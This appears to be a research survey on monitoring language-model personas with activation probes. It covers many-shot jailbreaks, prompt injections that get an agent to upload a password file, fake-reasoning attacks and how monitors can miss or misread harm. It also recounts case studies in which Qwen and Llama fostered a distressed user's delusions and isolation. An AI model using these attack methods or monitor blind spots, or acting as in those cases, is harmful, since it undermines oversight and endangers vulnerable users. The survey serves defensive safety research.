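In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asks a new harmful question. The attack doesn't have to name a character. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how these exchanges change the model's activations while the final question stays the same.

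Principal component analysis on a balanced set of harmful and benign prompts produced a two-dimensional map, on which the two kinds of prompt fell in different regions. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the activation at the last token of the attack fell in the harmful region when the attack contained one planted example. With 2, 4 and 8 examples it moved steadily toward the benign region, and with 16 it was fully on the benign side.

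One explanation, from the persona selection model, is that each planted reply is evidence that the assistant is the kind that answers harmful questions, so the language model becomes more likely to enact such an assistant. But it could also just be continuing a pattern in which an answer follows every question, as it would continue a list of words and their translations. The map can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers built it from harmful and benign prompts, not from characters.

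The map also doesn't show why a request moves toward the benign region. The last token carries information about both what the model has read and what it is going to write, so the move could mean that the model no longer represents the question as harmful, or that it still does but is about to answer anyway. Chowdhury and colleagues found the second pattern in roleplay attacks, and something similar could be happening here.

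Chen and colleagues prefer a third explanation, in which the examples have an effect like a brief round of harmful fine-tuning, although the model's stored parameters don't change. They approximate the shift in activations as:

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ ∇Z · ∇Lᵢ

Here N is the number of examples, η is a step size, ∇Lᵢ is the parameter change that would most increase the model's error on example i, and ∇Z describes how the activations respond to changes in the parameters. Because of the minus sign, the shift makes the harmful answers more likely.

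This derivation is less convincing than the measurements. It assumes what it is supposed to prove, because it defines the activation after the examples as the result of a training step. It also divides the sum of the examples' effects by N, the number of examples. If every example moves the activation in roughly the same direction, the sum grows in proportion to N and the division cancels that growth, so 16 examples should move the activation about as far as one. The formula would need a step size that increases with N to explain why the attack gets stronger with more examples.

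The comparison between fine-tuning and planted examples may still be useful. It doesn't rule out a change of persona, because fine-tuning can itself bring out a different character, as emergent misalignment shows. Researchers could check whether the persona changes by measuring the Assistant Axis and several persona vectors as they add examples. If only the refusal reading changes, the attack probably isn't replacing the persona.

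### Confusion about who is speaking

Planted exchanges might also work because the model mistakes the attacker's text for its own. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) suggested this as a possible explanation for many-shot attacks in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, but didn't test it. Their experiments are mostly about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model is processing for someone else, such as a web page.

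Chat software puts role tags around each part of a conversation to show where it came from. The main roles are the system prompt, the user, the model's private reasoning, its replies, and the output of tools such as a web browser. Developers train models to obey users but to treat tool output as information. Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's activations reflect the tags or just how the text sounds.

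Text with a user tag usually sounds like a user, so a probe trained on ordinary conversations might learn to recognise questions and requests and ignore the effect of the tag. To remove this confound, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags for five roles, which gave 1,250 examples per model. They also added random filler so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its role. Since topic, style and position no longer distinguished the roles, the probe could learn only from how the tags changed the activations.

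The probe gives a probability for each role at every token. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and name the others in the same way. They first tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b:

| How they tagged the conversation | Average probability that the model's reasoning is reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
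| Everything tagged as user text | 85% |

Tagging the model's reasoning as user text made no difference to the average, and the reasoning's Userness was only 2%. Similarly, when the researchers put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags and tested four models, average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never went above 20%.

This result is strong because the probe had no opportunity to learn what a user sounds like. The style of the text must move the activations in some of the same directions as the tags do, and move them further. But the result doesn't show that the model no longer represents the tags. The tags still had some effect, since the probability of the tool role was at most about 5% under user tags and 9% to 20% under tool tags. The model could also store information about the tags in directions that this probe doesn't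 read.

Ye and colleagues next tested whether the confusion affects the model's behaviour. In one attack, they followed a harmful request with fake reasoning that justified it, written in the style of the model's own reasoning. The probe gave this text an average reasoning probability of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Rewriting the same argument in ordinary prose cut the probability to 29% and the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones.

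The researchers also ran 1,000 trials with an agent, a model that can use tools and take several steps on its own. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of passwords. The command was always the same, but the researchers framed it in 212 different ways. In some framings they presented the text as coming from the user, and in others as coming from a tool. They measured Userness over the command alone. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

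A framing could raise Userness and also make the command more persuasive in some other way, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the role each framing claimed. Userness still predicted success, and they estimate that a 10-percentage-point rise in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The probe is therefore unlikely to be detecting only the word "user". A more convincing test would be to steer the model along the role directions without changing the text and see whether the success rate changes.

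All 1,000 trials used gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to attack. In an earlier test, an ordinary hidden command succeeded 26% of the time against it and at most 2% against the other OpenAI models. Ye and colleagues think models resist such commands because training has taught them to recognise common attacks. If so, a model could confuse a command's source and still refuse to carry it out.

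### A re-test with matched templates

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested role probes on two newer models, Qwen 3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. They used 2,000 prompt injections per model and 1,000 harmless documents, all in the same template, with a trusted task followed by external content. If attacks and harmless prompts had different formats, a detector could appear to recognise attacks when it had only learned to tell the formats apart.

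They reported the results as AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless document:

| Model | Successful attacks against harmless documents | Failed attacks against harmless documents | All attacks against harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.770 |

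None of these figures directly compares successful attacks with failed ones. The 0.822 for Qwen means that a successful attack outscores a harmless document 82% of the time, not that the probe can tell which attacks will succeed 82% of the time. The lower figure for failed attacks suggests that successful attacks tend to score higher than failed ones, which fits Ye and colleagues' result, but the difference is small on Gemma.

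In the re-test, Gupta and Tembey also changed the measure from the probability that the model takes the external content for a user's message to the probability that it takes it for a system prompt. They put the content in the user's turn instead of in a tool's output. They call this an exploratory adaptation. Ye and colleagues had found that in gpt-oss-20b the system-prompt probability depends heavily on position, with text near the start of the context looking like a system prompt whatever its tag. The matched template reduces that problem because it puts attacks and harmless documents in about the same place.

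Some of the difference between successful and failed attacks could also come from how Gupta and Tembey chose the attacks. They replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that told the model to treat the hidden instruction as authoritative, which might make the text sound more like a system prompt. The stronger versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. Since the difference is larger in Qwen, the added wording probably isn't the main cause.

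Another probe in the re-test, trained to detect whether a prompt contained an injection, showed the opposite pattern. On Qwen, it scored 0.637 for successful attacks and 0.898 for failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that obvious attacks are easier for the model to recognise and therefore to reject. A high reading on such a probe could mean the model has noticed the attack, while a high reading on a role probe could mean the attack is starting to work.

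### "Who wrote this text?" and "Which character am I?"

Role probes are about the source of a text, while the Assistant Axis is about the character writing the reply. A model can get either one wrong without the other. An agent that mistakes a hidden command for the user's request may upload the passwords while still acting as a polite and conscientious Assistant. In the insider-trading conversation, the user did give the instruction to play a broker, so Qwen could have represented the instruction's source correctly and still adopted the character.

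The two problems may also be connected. If a model mistakes planted text for its own earlier replies, it could treat that text as evidence about its character, and repeated examples could lead to a new persona. Ye and colleagues speculate that an enthusiastic product page could make an agent more enthusiastic and more likely to recommend the product, even if the page contains no command. An experiment could test this by taking both readings as an agent works through many such pages. If the pages change the agent's persona because it mistakes their source, they should have less effect when the same information is written in a style that the agent recognises as tool output.

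## Does the reading change before the harmful output appears?

A persona monitor can prevent harm only if its reading changes early enough to act on. Researchers can take the reading during one of the model's earlier replies, at the last token before its new reply, or during the new reply. A reading from an earlier reply can give warning a turn or more in advance. One taken at the last token before the new reply leaves less time, but by then the model has processed the user's whole message and has not yet started to answer.

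The reading averaged over the new reply comes too late to be a warning, because the software can't compute it until the reply is complete. A company could hold every reply until it has checked the reading, but by then it could also check the text.

### A reading from the turn before

*The Assistant Axis* includes a test of whether a reading from one turn predicts harm in the next. In the first turn, Lu and colleagues gave a model one of 275 roles and asked it one of 10 questions unrelated to the role or to the request that would follow. They continued each of these 2,750 first turns separately with each of 440 harmful questions, including one about how to carry out a ransomware attack. For each first turn, they averaged the reading over the model's first reply and calculated a harm rate, the share of the 440 second replies that a judge model marked as harmful.

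The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the higher the harm rate tended to be. The absolute correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the reading accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance in harm rates. The user hadn't yet asked for anything harmful when the model wrote the first reply, so the reading gave advance information about the harm rate.

Harmful replies were very rare after a first reply near the Assistant end. Further away, the harm rate depended on the role, and the demon role had a higher rate than the angel role at about the same distance. A normal reading is therefore better evidence of safety than a low reading is of danger. A correlation coefficient doesn't show this difference because it only measures how well the points fit one straight line. A normal reading still doesn't guarantee safety, since Qwen sometimes helped with the fake passport after its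 reading had recovered in the insider-trading conversation.

The correlations also make the reading look more useful for a single conversation than it is. Averaging over 440 questions removes most of the chance variation in individual answers, and a monitor has to deal with one answer at a time. The correlation with a single outcome is:

r(single reply) = r(harm rate) × SD(harm rate) / SD(single reply)

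Suppose 10% of all replies are harmful, and the harm rate varies between first turns with a standard deviation of 0.15. A single outcome, counted as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. A correlation of 0.45 with the harm rate then corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 × 0.15 / 0.3, or about 0.23, with a single outcome, which explains only about 5% of the variance in outcomes.

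The experiment is a weaker test of drift than of role-play. The researchers assigned the roles rather than letting them develop over many turns, and the assignment was still in the context when the harmful question arrived, so anyone reading the text could have seen that the model was playing a demon. In a real conversation, the reading could also go out of date quickly, because the user's latest message predicts much of where the next reply will fall on the axis.

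### Just before the model answers

A reading at the end of the prompt avoids that problem because it reflects the latest message. Runjin Chen and colleagues took persona-vector readings at this point while varying how strongly the system prompt encouraged a trait. According to Anthropic, the readings predicted which persona the model would adopt.

It matters a great deal whether the reading predicts behaviour under one type of prompt or only across different types. A deployed chatbot usually has a fixed system prompt, and its monitor has to work out which of the conversations under that prompt will go wrong. These made-up numbers show how the two can come apart:

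| System prompt | Reading before the reply | Evil score of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Discourages evil | 1 | 10 |
| Discourages evil | 2 | 0 |
| Encourages evil | 8 | 90 |
| Encourages evil | 9 | 80 |

Across all four rows the correlation is 0.96, but within each type of prompt, the higher reading goes with the less evil reply. The company could use these readings to identify which system prompt the chatbot had, which it already knows, but they would be misleading for comparing replies under the same type of prompt.

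Real readings are unlikely to be that perverse, but a correlation across the whole range of prompts will include some of this effect. *Neural Transparency* shows how closely readings can follow the instructions. For each trait, the researchers had Claude Haiku write five system prompts at each of five levels of intensity, and the persona scores rose roughly in line with the level. This is a good check that the vectors measure degrees of a trait, but it compares the scores with the intensity set in the prompts, whereas a monitor needs to predict the chatbot's behavior.

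The token at which the Assistant Axis is read also matters. Beckmann and Butlin's small experiment suggests that readings on the user's message describe the user, so a monitor would probably need to read the tokens that open the model's turn. Ye and colleagues' role probe can also be read before the model acts, but it predicts whether a hidden command will succeed, not which character will answer.

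### Three conversations that went wrong

Lu and colleagues also tracked the Assistant Axis reading through three longer conversations without a jailbreak, in which a person or another model played a vulnerable user. These conversations are the closest *The Assistant Axis* comes to testing whether the reading gives early warning of harmful output.

In the first conversation, the reading fell before the most clearly harmful replies. The user was talking to Qwen 3 32B about whether AI is conscious. Qwen hedged at first, saying "I am not aware in the way you are" but also that it was not just matching patterns. The reading fell as the user kept insisting that there was something more. It was already far from the Assistant when the user mentioned that their family was worried about them, and Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". Qwen later called the user a pioneer,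 and the reading stayed low.

The second conversation, also with Qwen, is less clearly a success, because the reading drifted down slowly over the same turns in which Qwen encouraged the user's isolation. The user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience, and Qwen offered itself as "someone who will always listen without judgment". It then encouraged the user's proposal to go off-grid. When the user decided never to talk to anyone else, Qwen promised to be with them forever, and it missed a possible allusion to suicide.

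In the third conversation, a user grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's early replies were cautious and described its goal as providing assistance, but it later wrote that it had "never interacted with anyone like you before". Near the end, the user wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea instead of responding to it as an emergency. The reading had been falling gradually before that reply, but so had the quality of the text. A person who read the claim of a special relationship would have had reason to worry several messages earlier.

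The reading fell before the worst reply in two of the three conversations, but it's much less clear that it fell before the first harmful one. Each point on these curves is an average over a whole reply, so any change within a reply is hidden. Lu and colleagues chose the conversations to illustrate harmful drift, so they can't be used to estimate how often a similar fall occurs without harmful output. In their larger experiment, the average therapy-like conversation also moved well outside the Assistant's range. An alarm set at the edge of that range would have gone off in many of those conversations, but the experiment didn't score them for harm.

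The case studies provide some evidence that the low readings contributed to the harm. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages but kept the projection from falling below a floor, the models stopped encouraging the delusions and the isolation. That makes it less likely that the reading was only a by-product of harmful text, but it doesn't show how much warning the reading would have given.

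Newer models may also fail in ways that a persona reading would miss. Axios' *Study* (2026) covers an evaluation by the nonprofit Transluce with more than 50,000 simulated multi-turn conversations. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent. Polishing a note is a bounded editing task, which usually keeps a model near the Assistant, so the reading could stay normal while the model helps a distressed user write a farewell note.

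### Measuring the warning time

Neither *The Assistant Axis* nor Anthropic's account of persona vectors reports the lead time, meaning how long before the first harmful reply a monitor would raise an alarm. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, propose a way to measure it for any failure that has a definite starting point, which they call the onset:

1. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 5% of healthy responses, and set the alarm threshold to meet it on one set of data.
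2. Keep the threshold fixed, run the monitor on new responses and record the first alarm in each.
3. Subtract the position of the onset from the position of the first alarm. An alarm at token 300 for a failure that begins at token 450 gives −150, a warning 150 tokens ahead. A positive result means the alarm came after the failure had begun.

De Negri and colleagues tested this method on repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They used linear probes on the activations of three open models. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began in Apertus and Llama, but after it began in Mistral.

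AUROC, the usual measure of a monitor, couldn't reveal such differences because it doesn't depend on when a high score occurs. In Apertus, AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the share of tokens just before the loop that the probe flagged was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the length limit also had an almost perfect AUROC, although it could never give advance warning.

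De Negri and colleagues also compare each monitor with alarms raised at random. If failures tend to begin late, a random alarm will often precede them. The same caution applies to persona drift, because the worst replies tend to come near the end of a long conversation.

Researchers could adapt the method by marking the first harmful reply in each conversation and counting the turns between it and the first alarm. Deciding which reply to mark would be difficult. For repetition loops, human reviewers kept the onset chosen by a judge model in 74% to 92% of the cases they confirmed. In the isolation conversation, one reviewer might choose the promise to always listen and another the encouragement to go off-grid, so the same alarm could count as early or late.

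Real transcripts would help. DelusionEval, a protocol from Stanford, uses 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from language models. It gives a model the history up to one of the user's messages and has it write the next reply. Rates of delusion-linked behaviour remained high, although some kinds were less common in larger and more recent models. Researchers could use the same protocol to take persona readings on open models. The readings would show how a model reacts to a troubled history, but not how it would drift from the start of the conversation, because another model wrote the earlier replies.

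### Would reading the text do as well?

An activation monitor needs access to the model's internals, so it should do something that a classifier reading the transcript can't. Neither *The Assistant Axis* nor Anthropic's account of persona vectors compares persona readings with such a classifier. The three case studies suggest that a transcript classifier would perform competitively, because the models' growing devotion or credulity was visible in their words.

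Text can give some early warning of deliberate attacks too. *PsychoPass* (2026) uses features of the messages to try to distinguish successful from failed attacks in 2,926 conversations, all cut to six turns. The AUROC was 0.70 with all six turns and 0.67 without the last, so most of the signal was available before the final turn, though it was never very strong. A persona monitor should have to beat this kind of result on the same conversations.

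General jailbreak detectors give a rough idea of how activations compare with text. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) reads the activation at the last token of a prompt and compares it with stored activations from about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples. At each of several layers, it finds the nearest stored examples and calculates the fraction that are malicious, then averages these fractions across the layers. The method works before the model writes anything and doesn't try to identify a persona.

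On text prompts, it did worse than two commercial models that simply read the prompt and judged it:

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Prompt injections missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE, using Gemma 3 | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| SALLIE, using Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0.5% |
| SALLIE, using SmolVLM2 | 30% | 76% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 7% | 1% | 0% |

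The comparison isn't entirely fair to activations, because they came from small open models, while the judges were stronger commercial ones. Azov and colleagues' method also needs only one pass through a model and generates no text. It had a clear advantage on attacks hidden in images. With Phi-3.5, it caught all 646 attacks but also flagged 11% of harmless images, while GPT-4.1 mini missed 33% of the image jailbreaks and 23% of the image injections. Activations may be most useful when the text omits relevant information. Azov and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work, so their results provide little evidence about gradual drift.

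Detecting a jailbreak also doesn't require detecting a new persona. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found consistent differences between activations for jailbreak and benign prompts in several model families, including base models. Base models have no trained Assistant persona for a jailbreak to displace, so at least in those models the difference must come from something else, such as the form or content of the prompts.

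### Warnings after the reply has begun

A monitor can also read activations token by token while the model writes, and stop the reply before the harmful part. *ForeSight* (2026) uses activations immediately after a reply's first token to forecast whether the whole reply will be harmful, and found them informative across several models. The dataset included only replies on which all the judge models agreed, which probably made the task easier by leaving out ambiguous cases. The first token can also reveal a refusal, so a fair comparison would give a text classifier that token as well.

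*AERIC* (2026) looks for harm that isn't obvious from the words, such as dangerous advice in a supportive tone. At each token it combines three scores:

g = f − αc + βr

Here f estimates whether harmful text is about to begin, c measures signs that the reply is safe and supportive, and r measures how far the reply has moved in an unsafe direction for that prompt. The weights α and β set how much c and r count. Subtracting c helps prevent false alarms when a reply is emotionally intense but appropriate, a correction that a monitor measuring only distance from the Assistant lacks.

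The researchers compared their monitor, AERIC, with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model that checks text as it appears. Using activations from Qwen 3 8B, AERIC had an AUROC of 0.714 on a set of unsafe dialogues, compared with 0.683 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On harmful advice, the scores were 0.858 and 0.822. These gains are modest, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. They also come from scores at the end of each reply, so they are evidence that AERIC classifies better, not that it warns earlier. AERIC's clearest advantage is speed, as it added 2.3% to the response time while Qwen3Guard-Stream added 79%.

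A separate test did measure timing, and the monitor raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens of the answer on 47% to 74% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the dataset. The researchers had set the threshold to allow false alarms on at most 10% of safe calibration examples. However, every prompt in this test was a harmful request, so an early alarm could reflect what the user had asked, whether or not the model was going to comply.

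### Most alarms would probably be false

Suppose a company monitors a million conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 turns harmful. Its monitor catches 80% of the harmful conversations and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others.

| | Conversations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Turn harmful | 1,000 | 800 |
| Stay harmless | 999,000 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,780 |

Only 800 of the 20,780 alarms are real, or about 1 in 26, and the monitor misses 200 harmful conversations. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. In general, if p is the share of conversations that turn harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then:

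share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When p is small, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few harmful cases. Raising s from 80% to 100% adds only 200 real alarms. Keeping s at 80% and cutting f from 2% to 0.1% reduces false alarms to 999 and makes 44% of all alarms real.

The value of p is unknown, but harmful conversations may well be rare. The Pulitzer Center cites OpenAI's October 2025 disclosure that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1 in 1,400, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure counts people who may have been unwell, and many of their conversations may have been harmless, but other kinds of harm would add to the total. OpenAI has said the estimate is uncertain and may change significantly.

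A false-alarm rate can also rise after testing. Azov and colleagues set their thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation prompts, but with Gemma 3 the false-alarm rate on new text prompts was 6%. At that rate, the company in the example would get 59,940 false alarms along with its 800 real ones. Probes can also lose accuracy as a conversation changes, which could raise the rate further.

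False alarms are more likely in long conversations. If the 2% rate applied to each turn and the turns were independent, a 15-turn conversation would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹⁵). Readings from neighbouring turns are probably related, so the real figure should be lower, but a company would still need to set its threshold based on the false-alarm rate per conversation.

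A low success rate may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check that takes little compute. In the original example, the company would send about 2% of its conversations to a slower, more careful classifier instead of all of them. Stopping the chat after every alarm would be much harder to justify.

The false alarms would also affect some users more than others. A novelist may want the model to write in a voice far from the Assistant's. In *The Assistant Axis*, Gemma drifted somewhat even in ordinary writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. If 4% of conversations were harmless fiction or role-play and the monitor raised an alarm on half of them, that alone would be a 2% false-alarm rate, and nearly all the false alarms would affect people writing stories.

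Neither Lu and colleagues nor Anthropic's account of persona vectors reports a false-alarm rate on harmless fiction. A good test would use pairs of conversations with the same villain. The model would write his lines in both, but refuse a real request for harm in one and comply in the other. If the persona reading is equally low in both, the monitor can detect the villain but not whether the model will comply with a harmful request.

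## Does the reading keep its meaning as the conversation changes?

An alarm threshold is only useful if a given reading means the same thing on the fifteenth turn as on the first. Researchers usually fit their directions to short exchanges, often a single question and answer, and then apply them to long conversations. If how the model represents a concept changes during the conversation, the reading can change while the persona stays the same, or fail to change when the persona does.

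The clearest evidence that a reading can change meaning during a conversation concerns truth rather than persona. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction that separated true answers from false ones. They found that a conversation could swap the true and false sides of this direction on some subjects while leaving them unchanged on others.

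### Fitting a factuality direction

Most of the experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers had a language model write yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" the right answer half the time, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word.

They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" as its reply and once with "No", and recorded the activations while it processed that word. This let them measure how the model represents both answers, including the one it would never give. They then fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to predict whether an answer was factual, and tested it on the other 10%.

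If φ(q, a) is the regression's score for answer a to question q, the margin is:

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Suppose there are two questions. At the start of a conversation the right answers score 3 and 2 and the wrong ones score −2 and −1, so the margin is 5 + 3 = 8. Later the right answers score −1 and 0 and the wrong ones score 1 and 2, so the margin is −2 − 2 = −4. A negative margin means the regression scores the wrong answers as more factual overall than the right ones.

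The first test was a short script in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees, then gives two wrong answers, one placing all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The margin on unrelated science questions shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the two wrong answers. A direction for ethics, fitted the same way, also flipped.

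The direction may have tracked the answer expected in context, which is normally the true one, so this result doesn't show that Gemma represented the facts about sound in space any differently. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction after adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, labelled according to the real facts. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would get those examples wrong. They used the refitted direction for their main conversation experiments.

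### Consciousness and chakras

The researchers next replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, taken from earlier research, an AI discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, written by a language model, an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras, the body's supposed energy centres, and ends up describing itself as a god. At several points in each conversation, the researchers added test questions and took the reading.

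The margin stayed roughly the same on general questions but went from positive to negative on questions about the conversation's topic. By the end of the consciousness conversation, answers in which Gemma claimed to have subjective experiences scored as more factual along the direction than answers in which it denied having them.

Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
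|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The consciousness row relies on the assumption that a language model has no experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras conversation is a better test because its right answers are less ambiguous. In that conversation, both the answers and the reading went wrong, so a lie detector built on the reading would have labeled the false claims as factual.

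The result doesn't seem to depend on technical choices. The flip appeared in every layer where the direction could distinguish true from false, starting about a third of the way through the model. It also appeared when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. Contrast-consistent search, a method that finds a truth direction without labelled answers, did worse, often falling below chance even on general facts after a long conversation.

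### The reading follows the role

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality reading swings back and forth with the side the model is taking. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that these swings come from role-playing rather than a lasting change in knowledge or belief. That seems right, since a settled belief shouldn't alternate from one message to the next.

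The chakras reading could also partly recover. The researchers added one exchange in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The margin on chakra questions then moved much of the way back but stayed below chance. Unexpectedly, the margin on general facts got worse, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

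Fiction had much less effect. The readings barely changed when the model wrote a story, at the user's request, about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name changed them more, but far less than the conversation on the same theme. Subject matter alone therefore can't explain the flip. It also seems to matter whether the model has been speaking in the role or telling a story about it.

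Larger models changed more. Gemma 3 12B showed a somewhat weaker version of the same flip, while the 4B version changed little, perhaps because it follows long conversations less well. Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B flipped on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no earlier conversation, so the researchers had no reliable baseline for the longer tests.

This is less damaging for a persona monitor than for a truth probe, because a persona reading is supposed to change when the model changes roles. It would be a problem if the same persona gave different readings at the start and end of a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test persona directions for this. A researcher could do so by assigning the same character on the first turn of some conversations and the fifteenth turn of others, then comparing the projections.

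The effect of steering can also change with the conversation. The researchers fitted another direction at the token just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma say "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma say "no" more often, but after the consciousness conversation it worked as expected. An intervention that passes a test in one long conversation can therefore have the opposite effect in another.

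Keeping the projection onto the Assistant Axis from falling had the intended effect in Lu and colleagues' three long conversations. This is somewhat reassuring about the axis, but three conversations are too few to estimate how often the method would work.

### Why prompted role-play looks so different

These results seem to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that prompting a model to play Darwin barely made it represent Darwin's mistakes as true. The most obvious of several differences between the studies is the length of the conversation, but Sturgeon and colleagues' in-context examples, which amount to a fairly long dialogue, also had little effect.

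Those examples, however, were about the character's life and contained no arguments for the aether or any other theory on the test. In the chakras conversation, the model had spent several turns making claims about the subject of the test questions. This may be the most important difference, and it would also explain why general facts held steady. To check, researchers could have "Darwin" defend the aether for ten turns, then take readings on the aether and on other errors he would accept but hasn't discussed.

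The kind of question probably matters too. The right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on who "you" refers to, and it might be "yes" for the character the model is playing, whereas the claim that the aether exists is false whoever is speaking. The table gives this some support, because Gemma's accuracy about its own identity fell to 63.3% after the chakras conversation while its accuracy on general facts stayed at 95.0%. But the questions about chakras flipped as well, so the meaning of "you" probably isn't the whole explanation.

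The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. The margin can turn negative when scores for right answers fall, even if scores for wrong answers don't rise. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly tested whether false claims moved toward the true end. In one set of their results, a system prompt lowered the reading by 1.61 for truths the character would accept and by 0.91 for falsehoods the character would accept. The gap therefore shrank by 0.70, which is the direction of change Lampinen and colleagues found. This is weak evidence because it comes from layer 30, where the truth probe is unreliable on chat text.

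The choice of layer may matter more generally. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the layer at which truth becomes readable depends on whether a statement requires only recall or several steps of reasoning. Directions from early layers can also reflect surface features, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. Since the flip in Gemma held across the later layers, a poor choice of layer probably didn't cause it.

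Which token researchers read is probably not the main reason. Lampinen and colleagues took the reading from the model's own "Yes" or "No", and Sturgeon and colleagues took it from statements in the user's turn, but moving those statements into the model's turn made little difference.

A difference between the models is harder to rule out as an explanation. If larger models always changed more, Llama 3.3 70B should have shown a bigger effect than Gemma 3 27B, but that trend comes only from the Gemma family. The two groups didn't test any model in common, so running both experiments on one model would be a simple way to narrow down the explanations.

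Training a probe to handle one reason for false answers evidently doesn't guarantee that it will handle others. Von Klinski and colleagues got a truth probe to work well on prompted personas by training it on examples where the system prompt demanded wrong answers. The opposite-day training was a similar precaution, but the direction still flipped.

### The same trait under another persona

A direction can also measure something relative to the character speaking. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B repeatedly choose between pairs of tasks. They used these choices to score how strongly each model favoured each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations. They trained the probe only on the default Assistant.

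They then took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and followed every request with a reply that complied. When Gemma was the Assistant, the probe's reading was 4.52 lower for the harmful replies than for the harmless ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the reading was 1.15 higher for the harmful replies. A comparison probe that used a separate text-embedding model on the same conversations scored the harmful replies lower in both cases, so the difference in wording probably doesn't explain why the first probe's result reversed.

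The direction seems to represent something like "good by the current persona's standards". A developer who used low readings to detect harmful behavior would catch it while the Assistant was speaking but miss it once an evil persona had taken over. The effect of steering also depended on the persona. Adding the direction appeared to make the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the Assistant was.

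In that experiment, the same direction stayed informative across personas, but the direction for a trait can also change. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, extracted trait vectors again while the model played prompted personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and in the effects of steering.

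If the direction for a trait shifts during a conversation, a monitor still using the old direction can misread the trait. When the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of c, a change of size s along the new direction registers as c × s on the old one. With c = 0.6, a rise of 5 in flattery would register as only 3, and an alarm set at 4 would not go off. Changes unrelated to flattery could also move the reading, because the old direction now points partly toward something else.

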